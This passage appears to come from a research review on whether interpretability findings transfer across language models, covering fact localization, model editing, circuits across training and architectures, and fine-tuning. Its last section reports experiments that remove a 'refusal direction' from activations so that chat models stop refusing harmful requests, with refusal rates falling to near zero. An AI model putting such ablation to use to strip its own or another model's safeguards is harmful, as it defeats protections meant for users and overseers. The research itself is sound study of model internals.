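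| Model | Restoration strongest in | Drop from severing attention | Drop from severing MLPs | Knockout points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | early MLPs | 31.32% | 69.52% | early MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | early MLPs | 10.82% | 89.40% | early MLPs |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | early attention | 8.25% | 83.55% | early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | early attention | −0.14% | 83.60% | early attention |

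Only the restoration test separates the Qwen-based models from the others. By the severing test, all four models depend on their MLPs, and the Qwen-based models depend on attention even less than GPT-2 XL does.

Choe and colleagues concluded that severing had failed to suppress attention, because information can take another route when one is blocked. They switched to a third test, knockout, which sets the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They also counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens for the subject were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, instead of measuring the probability of the right answer. The knockout results matched those from restoration, and they concluded that Qwen-based models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs.

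This is weaker support than it looks. The new measure shows whether a model produces words related to Marie Curie, which it might do without being able to recall where she was born. Setting five layers of attention to zero is also a drastic change that could disrupt almost any processing of a name.

The restoration and severing results may be compatible. If early attention gathers information that the MLPs then use, restoring attention's output helps by giving the MLPs better input. Once the hidden state is clean, attention has little left to add, but the MLPs still need to process it. Attention's most obvious role, combining the separate tokens of a name, can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen pattern remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects.

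An independent comparison supports a milder version of Choe and colleagues' claim. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced factual recall in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same relative noise level. In both models, the main early site was the MLPs at the last subject token, but early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen. Choe and colleagues' appendix also describes the Qwen family as using both MLPs and attention.

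The DeepSeek model in the table is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model, so it isn't an independent family. The distilled version of Llama gives results similar to Llama's. Grouped by ancestry, the 17 models are five GPT models, four Llamas and eight Qwens, and the evidence for the attention pattern comes mostly from the Qwen family.

The other families also have exceptions. Early attention contributes noticeably in GPT-2 Large, and in Llama-3.2-3B the knockout test points to attention instead of MLPs. One distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave inconsistent results.

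Choe and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs and found none. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but their results differ in the restoration test. The total number of attention heads doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen models with 336 and 1,920 heads behave alike, while GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, whose totals of 1,200 and 1,024 fall between those, show the MLP pattern. MLP width and vocabulary size also failed to explain the difference. The families also differ in training data, and this comparison can't separate the effects of data from those of design.

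### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba is a larger departure from GPT. It is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that reads text token by token and carries forward a running state, instead of looking back at every earlier token. It has no separate attention and MLP blocks. Every layer is the same kind of block, whose output for a token is

$$o = W_o\,(s \otimes g)$$

where $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens, $g$ is a gate computed from the current token alone, and $\otimes$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The matrix $W_o$ converts the result into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

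Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They swapped the subject, for example "Michael Jordan" for "Pelé", rather than adding noise, so that the corrupted run gave a different answer. They then restored states from the clean run, using 400 facts.

Mamba had the same two sites for factual recall as transformers: the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and the end of the prompt in the late layers. Up to layer 46 of 64, hidden states had a strong effect only at the subject, and after that the effect moved abruptly to the last token of the prompt.

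Mamba's components don't match those of transformers as well. The state $s$ had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. No Mamba component had strong effects only at the early site, as MLPs do in transformers. The gate $g$ came closest, but its effects were very weak. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked one path at a time, $W_o$ mattered most at both sites. Recall therefore happened in the same place and at roughly the same time in Mamba as in transformers, but the components had different roles.

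In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) followed this up by testing several Mamba models, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison knew, and blocked information from flowing from chosen tokens to the last token, over nine layers at a time. In every model, blocking information from the subject's tokens in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer.

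The two designs used the other tokens differently. GPT-2 depended on the words for the relation, such as "was born in", in its very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in late layers. In Mamba-1, stopping the last token from drawing on itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly one, which Endy and colleagues could not explain. The two designs share the route from subject to answer, but a complete map of how a transformer recalls a fact would be wrong for Mamba.

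### Models that don't read from left to right

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site arises because the models process text from left to right. Such a model can first identify the subject at the end of the subject's name, so any model of this kind might learn to recall facts there.

Masked diffusion language models can be used to test whether the recall site depends on reading left to right. They learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and they write by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps. Park and Jo traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and found the same early MLP site at the last subject token as in left-to-right models. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the site, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so left-to-right reading can't be necessary for the site. It may still sharpen the site, since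 the peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the paired models knew with similar confidence.

Components in the same location can still have different functions in different models. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) hid the subject in LLaDA and restored parts of the network. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the eight MLPs after the first layer recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to the words for the relation preserved 84% of the attention layer's effect.

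In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs at the token "Curie" have no access to the words "was born in", because those words come later. The MLPs have to look up Marie Curie in general, and the model selects her birthplace afterwards. In LLaDA, the early MLPs look up Marie Curie and the question about her birth together. Activation patching maps of the two models could therefore look nearly the same even though the MLPs at the shared location look up different things.

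The difference matters for editing. Editing LLaDA with one sentence may not change its answers to other wordings or to the reverse question, such as who was born in Warsaw. On a test of reverse questions, editing methods taken from left-to-right models raised LLaDA's accuracy by less than three percentage points, while a method that Guo and colleagues designed to cover several wordings and both directions raised it from 22.4% to 63.2%.

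### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their localization by editing at it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the last subject token are the key $k_*$, and the MLP's output is the value. ROME first searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

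$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts.

ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that facts sit in these MLPs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the connection fact by fact. For each of the 652 facts in GPT-J, it compared the strength of the trace at a layer with the success of an edit there, at nine different layers. Success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

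$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger trace were very slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). They should have been easier to edit if tracing showed where to edit. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

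ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing a fact. Across these methods and tasks, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most in an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up, in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject.

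The study's explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Newer evidence of redundancy fits this. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest sets of layers that a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. They tested 2,000 facts per model in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. About 80% of facts in each model had at least one alternative set, usually deeper in the network. An edit could then succeed at any step the answer depends on, wherever the fact is stored. The alternative sets only appeared when the researchers intervened, so it's unclear whether the models use them in normal operation.

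Causal tracing can help researchers choose which layer to edit if they average its results over many facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In each model, editing one fixed layer worked nearly as well for most datasets as choosing the best layer for each fact. Causal tracing found better layers than random choice did, but usually not the best one. On one set of biographical facts in Gemma, editing the layer chosen by tracing gave a rewrite accuracy of 68%, compared with 85% for the best fixed layer.

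A method based on gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with its weights, generally picked better layers to edit than tracing did, and it needed no trial edits. The best layers were in different parts of the network in the three models, so an editing team has to search again when it switches models, though it can reuse a layer for new facts in the same model.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests instead that researchers may be tracing the wrong stage of recall. It hypothesizes that edits should target the MLPs that look up a fact rather than the components that later extract it for the answer, because a fact left in the residual stream may still be extracted another way. On this view, a location could still be a good guide to editing if researchers first worked out what happens there.

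Inferring a concept's location from a successful edit is also unreliable. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used a probe to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and a standard steering method worked much better on these than on random heads. But when they used optimization to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as training across the whole model.

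The result on truthfulness may not carry over fully to facts about a single subject, but it still weakens the evidence for transfer that comes from successful edits. ROME can insert facts into Mamba by editing any of three matrices over a wide range of layers. This shows that the editing method transfers, but it is little evidence of where Mamba stores its facts.

The field has lacked a model in which researchers know where knowledge is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed by fixing which weights will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on it. Researchers can then check a localization method against the true location, instead of against another method that may share its errors.

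### At which level does the finding hold?

The exact location of fact recall doesn't transfer between families, partly because they have different numbers of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, or experts, the location also includes the expert. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) singles out expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has no counterpart in GPT-2 XL because that model has no experts.

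The finding holds only loosely at the second level, relative depth or component type. GPT, Llama and Qwen models, Mamba and diffusion language models recall facts at the last subject token in the early to middle layers. But "early to middle" covers about half of a network, and more precise measurements differ. Hochman and colleagues found that processing of the subject could stop, on average, after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which are relative depths of 0.14 and 0.22. MLPs are probably the main site of recall in all three transformer families, with a varying contribution from attention, but Mamba has no equivalent component.

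For choosing where to edit, the finding holds only at the fifth level. Researchers have to search again in each new model for the place to edit, and causal tracing isn't the best way to find it.

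## Does a mechanism stay in place as a model trains longer or grows larger?

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the location of fact recall varies between them. Comparing models within one family leaves fewer possible explanations. Many such comparisons use Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens and released 154 checkpoints of it.

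Much of this work follows two mechanisms, the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and induction heads. IOI means finishing a sentence like "After Anna and Tom met at the park, Tom handed the ball to" with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Researchers first mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where it consists of several types of attention head. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, they attend to the earlier passage and raise the score of "B". They rely on previous-token heads, usually in earlier layers, which give each token information about the one before it.

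### One algorithm, changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured task performance in models with up to 12 billion. The four tasks were IOI, matching a pronoun to a name, completing a range of years and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much patching each connection between components would change the output. They then kept the smallest set of connections with the largest estimated effects that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

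The important heads appeared after a similar number of tokens in models of every size. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned IOI about as fast as the one with 160 million.

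Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The model's main successor head, which makes "12" more likely after "11", lost that function near the end of training, just as a head six layers later began performing it. Performance on the tasks stayed steady. The head that performs a function can therefore change even within a single training run.

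To see whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and then name-mover heads copy the other name while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one. With path patching, they gave each step a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected type of head}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could influence that step}}$$

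Ablating a component means disabling it or overwriting its output. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores held steady once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. One small difference was that Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, which the larger models used to detect the repeated name. Because the team reselected the heads at every checkpoint, the result shows that the types of component persist, which is the second level of transfer, but a researcher would still have to find the heads again.

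Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the years task. A circuit's size could also fluctuate a lot during training, even when its algorithm stayed the same.

These steady scores cover only the period after the circuit has formed, in models without a special final stage of training. Before then, according to *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Pythia models go through a phase in which they choose the repeated name more often than chance, and the causal roles of components later reverse. Many newer models also finish with a short stage on curated data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens. Its measure of how much the model needs the IOI circuit was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main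 stage, but 9–13% after a final stage of about 51 billion tokens. The circuit may still operate, with backup components that can replace it, but disabling it no longer has the effect that earlier checkpoints would suggest.

### How much of the change comes from the method?

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits at different checkpoints by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. Similarity was generally higher and steadier in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed noticeably even late in training.

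Some of that change may be noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but each circuit's distinctive connections also helped with the other words. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also returned different circuits. The method could detect a real difference, since it separated two rules in small transformers trained to use both. Low overlap between circuits from different checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism has changed. The head swaps in Pythia-160M are firmer evidence of movement, because they come from scoring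 what each head does.

High overlap between the top-scoring heads of two checkpoints can also mislead. Sheng and Fu compared checkpoints of a small transformer that predicts steps in proofs, including one with most of its weights set to zero (*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, 2026). The ten top-scoring heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule chose among them. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

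### When and where attention heads form

Trott distinguishes five properties of a mechanism that could generalize across models: its job, its approximate depth, when it appears in training, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies. He treats a shared job as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other properties as extra evidence that can hold or fail separately. He thinks the mechanisms most likely to generalize are those that work directly on tokens and plainly help to predict the next one. Induction heads meet both conditions, but a mechanism for a concept that humans defined in advance may not.

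He tested timing and position on previous-token heads, using nine random seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. For head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, he measured

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \cdots + A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

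The heads were more consistent in when they formed than in where. In all four sizes, the strongest head's score rose at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variance across all 36 models. The developmental curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But in Pythia-14M, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

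Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and peaked higher. This is consistent with Tigges and colleagues' finding that extra size stopped helping only beyond a certain point, since Trott's largest model has only 410 million parameters. Trott can date the onset only roughly because he used 16 checkpoints, which are spaced by doubling up to step 512. He also measured the heads' attention patterns without testing whether the models depend on these heads.

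Size matters more for the timing of harder skills. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters on prompts that pair items with labels. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. Between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, the smaller model learned to withhold a label when none had been repeated, while the larger one had mostly learned this by 42 billion. By 630 billion tokens, the larger model could also retrieve the label for an item's class. The smaller one never learned to do this, so it can't stand in for the larger one in studies of that skill.

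*What Survives the Reset* (2026) suggests that a circuit's position varies between seeds because it depends on where the circuit first starts to form. It trained models briefly before the main round of training and found that the induction circuit from the first round determined where induction heads formed in the second. An artificially constructed circuit had the same effect. If chance early in ordinary training also determines the location, induction heads could easily form in different layers in two seeds but on the same timetable. The location isn't necessarily permanent, as the swaps in Pythia-160M show, and these experiments used far less text than Pythia-160M's training.

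### Does sharing keys and values concentrate a circuit?

In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA), the shared design of Llama and Qwen, saves memory by having fewer sets of keys and values than query heads. With $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ shared sets, each set serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ heads, and head $i$ computes

$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

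where $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is the number of the head's group. In a layer with 12 query heads and two sets, heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 the other.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. He disabled heads one after another and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

| Model | Layers | Layer of top IOI head | Heads for IOI | Heads for induction | Heads for facts |
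|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 5 | no circuit found | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column covers facts that all three models in a family can recall. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention (GQA) concentrates circuits in a few heads, and that a model's attention design predicts how concentrated its circuits are better than its size does.

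However, a "head" probably doesn't mean the same thing in the two families. For facts, the top heads in the three Qwen models are numbers 7, 6 and 0, in groups of seven, six and seven, so each is the first head of its group. One would expect this if disabling any head also disabled the others in its group, because they would all get the same score. Disabling one head in Qwen2.5-1.5B would then remove six, while Pythia-1.4B needs only two removed for IOI, so Qwen would no longer need fewer heads on that task. For facts, the difference would still be large, at six heads against 50.

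The evidence that GQA circuits are more stable is also uneven. Venkatesh compared results on the facts each model recalls with results on the easier facts its whole family recalls. In Qwen the results were the same for both sets, while in Pythia-6.9B the number of heads needed rose from 4 to 93. But the shared facts make up 70–86% of each Qwen model's own set and only 24% of Pythia-6.9B's, and two nearly identical sets should give similar results in any model. Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92%, needs 135 heads for both sets.

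Within Qwen2.5, the location of factual recall changes greatly with model size. Disabling all the attention heads in layer 0 lowers accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model, whose top head is in layer 4. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, meaning a sudden change above a critical size, but the data include no model between 0.5B and 1.5B, so they can't show whether the change is sudden. The paper is also inconsistent about how concentrated recall is in the smallest model, giving eight heads in the text but one in the table.

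It is also doubtful that layer 0 holds a specific circuit, because everything later in the network builds on its output and it is the bottleneck for both facts and IOI in the two larger models. The control experiments disabled heads in other layers, so they don't rule out that damage to layer 0 disrupts the model in general. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) searched for small IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found five, whose most common components were outside layer 0. A head in layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, a head in layer 19 appeared in four, and no other component appeared in more than three.

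Comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 can't isolate the effect of attention design, as Venkatesh acknowledges, because the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, with plain completions for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen. The contrast between Llama and Qwen also showed that GQA alone doesn't determine how a model recalls facts. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) offers some support from another design, in which keys and values share a compressed source. All five induction heads it found were in one layer, though this is again evidence from a single model. A proper test would train matched models with and without GQA on the same data, preferably from several seeds.

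### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Heads are large units, and a head could keep its role while the concepts it handles change. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked features for subject–verb agreement in three models with about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would have unrelated dictionaries, so they trained crosscoders, which give several checkpoints one shared set of latents. They then estimated how much setting each latent to zero would change the model's preference for the right verb. A latent's relative indirect effect at checkpoint $c$ is its share of the total:

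$$\text{RelIE}_i^{(c)} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{(c)}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{(c')}|}$$

A latent that matters equally at three checkpoints scores a third at each.

The Pythia checkpoints were at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. At these three points, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most early on. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature for prepositions had almost all its effect at the end. In general, features for particular word fragments gave way to features for grammatical classes. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but new features kept appearing. In BLOOM, features for single languages partly merged into features shared across languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

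A stable score on a task does not mean that a feature found at an early checkpoint still matters later. Bayazit and colleagues studied only the middle layer, and a feature that seems to vanish there could have moved to another layer, or could still be readable without affecting the choice of verb. They also labelled the latents by hand, and many at the early checkpoints had no clear meaning.

### Testing for the same algorithm without describing it

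Researchers usually decide whether two models use the same algorithm by working out both circuits and comparing them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require a description of either algorithm. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for a linear map between them. If the algorithms are the same, either should be equally likely to be closer. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ the number in which the model's own variant is closer, the score is

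$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the variant is closer in 11 of 20 comparisons, then $s/n = 1.1$ and congruity is 0.9. If it is closer in all 20, congruity is 0.

To check the test, Sun and Toneva built 600 small transformers that detect whether a list is a permutation, using six known algorithms. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting-based algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting-based algorithm with a counting-based one averaged 0.01. On IOI, with models from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier circuit studies, which found one algorithm across Pythia sizes and a somewhat different one in GPT-2.

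If the test is right, studying IOI in Pythia-160M is enough to understand it in Pythia-2.8B. But models from one family share training data, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. Results from two families aren't enough to tell whether the similarity comes from the algorithm or the data. The test also needs a known circuit, so that it can leave those components alone, which limits how much work it saves on a new model.

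Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, separates what two models represent from where they represent it. He compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust programming constructs. For each construct, such as a `for` loop, he identified the MLP units that were active in every prompt that used it. He then calculated the fraction of these units that were inactive when the construct's keyword appeared outside that role, such as in a comment.

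Largely the same constructs had the most specific units in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the specific units peaked around layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek, so neither layer number nor relative depth (about 0.65 against 0.2) transferred. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because Wilam used the same activation threshold for both models, whose activations may differ in scale. Probes also detected the constructs with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen. He tested the units causally only for Python in Qwen, where disabling them had a clear, specific effect for four of seven constructs.

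*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) used patching and also found no common pattern of layers across CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. For Rust, one of its searches found a single MLP in layer 9 of CodeLlama-7B, but an MLP in layer 3 and a head in layer 19 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Several of the paper's smallest circuits failed a test of whether they were specific to syntax, so some of the differences between them may not reflect how the models process code. Wilam advises using the list of constructs from one model as a starting point for the next, but searching for the layers again.

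## Which locations and directions survive fine-tuning?

Findings are more likely to transfer to a fine-tuned model than to a separately trained one, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's numbering and coordinates. OpenJourney, for example, has the same style and object layers as its parent, SD-v1-5. In language models, the most important kind of further training is post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chat model that answers questions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers often study one and want to apply the result to the other.

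### Facts stay where they were

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and the instruct version, which went through the developer's full post-training. The SFT and instruct versions each come directly from the base model.

To locate facts, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". Four examples in the prompt showed the model that it should answer TRUE or FALSE. They patched one hidden state at a time from the true statement into a run on the false one, and measured

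$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Averaging this over many pairs, for every layer and token, gives a map of where the model handles such facts.

The tracing maps of the base and post-trained models were very similar. In 25 of 27 usable comparisons, the correlation was about 0.98 or higher, and the lowest was 0.97. A 28th comparison was unusable because the Mistral SFT model labeled most false statements true, so tracing could not work. The locations also stayed the same for a dataset of facts from the SFT models' training data.

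The correlations probably overstate the match. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the scale to zero, which makes large parts of any two maps identical. The strong effects were all at the subject, the object and the last token, and an unrelated model would probably show them there too. Even so, single entries differed by up to half of the scale. The study doesn't include a correlation between Llama and Mistral, which both have 32 layers. This would have given a baseline for models without shared ancestry.

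Individual neurons provide stronger evidence that exact locations survive fine-tuning. Entropy neurons, found in the last MLP, adjust how confident a model is with little effect on which token it prefers. Du and colleagues picked the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model from its weights. In five pairs of base and post-trained models, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both models. The last MLP in these models has more than 10,000 neurons, so two unrelated selections of ten would rarely share even one.

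A concept can keep its location while the activations there change. To test this, the team patched hidden states from one version of a model into another. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. The team concludes that post-training keeps the base model's way of representing facts and adds new ways that the base model can't use. A tool made on the base model is therefore more likely to work on the post-trained model than the reverse, at least for facts.

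### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

Du and colleagues next tested two directions. For truthfulness, they took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. They computed this direction on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating the process so that each dataset was the test set once.

When used as a probe on the instruct model, the base model's direction was about as accurate as the instruct model's own. In Llama, it classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's direction. The two directions' accuracies never differed by more than four percentage points in Llama or five in Mistral.

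The direction could also change the model's answers. Let $P$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ on false statements, and $\tilde{P}$ the same average after adding the direction. The intervention effect is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

If the average rises from −0.9 to 0.62 (made-up figures), the effect is 1.52/1.9, or 0.8. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels every false statement true with full confidence. A mirrored formula covers true statements. In the instruct version of Llama, the effects ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with the instruct model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. The base model's direction therefore worked unchanged, which is transfer at the third level.

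For refusal, they compared 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones, and chose the layer and token position at which the resulting direction worked best. They then counted how many answers opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't". They added the direction on harmless requests to see if it was sufficient for refusal, and removed it on harmful ones to see if it was necessary. The table shows the share of answers that were refusals:

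| Target model | Test | No intervention | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | added, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| | removed, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | added, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| | removed, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | added, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
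| | removed, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | added, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| | removed, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had little effect. The results for the other two models are less clear. The base direction made the Llama SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, and in Qwen, removing it had almost as much effect as removing the fine-tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues count Qwen as another failure to transfer, but only the test in which they added the direction supports that.

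The SFT model's direction worked much better in the instruct version of Llama than the base model's did. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests to 98%, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones to 36%. So the instruct model seems to share more of its refusal mechanism with the SFT model than with the base model, even though the SFT and instruct models learned to refuse from different data.

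Part of the contrast in Llama may arise because the team took the directions from different tokens. The best direction came from the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a request and marks where the answer should begin. Comparing these directions therefore mixes the effects of training and token position. Gemma is better evidence, because both of its directions came from the last token at layer 23, and the base direction still failed.

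### Reading a direction and intervening with it

Another finding seems to contradict these results. In four pairs of base and chat models, researchers took the refusal direction from the chat model and measured its cosine similarity with the activations of both models. In both, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. This suggests that the refusal direction already exists in the base model and that post-training makes use of it.

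The findings are compatible because one is about reading the chat model's direction in the base model, while the other is about using a direction from the base model to intervene in the chat model.

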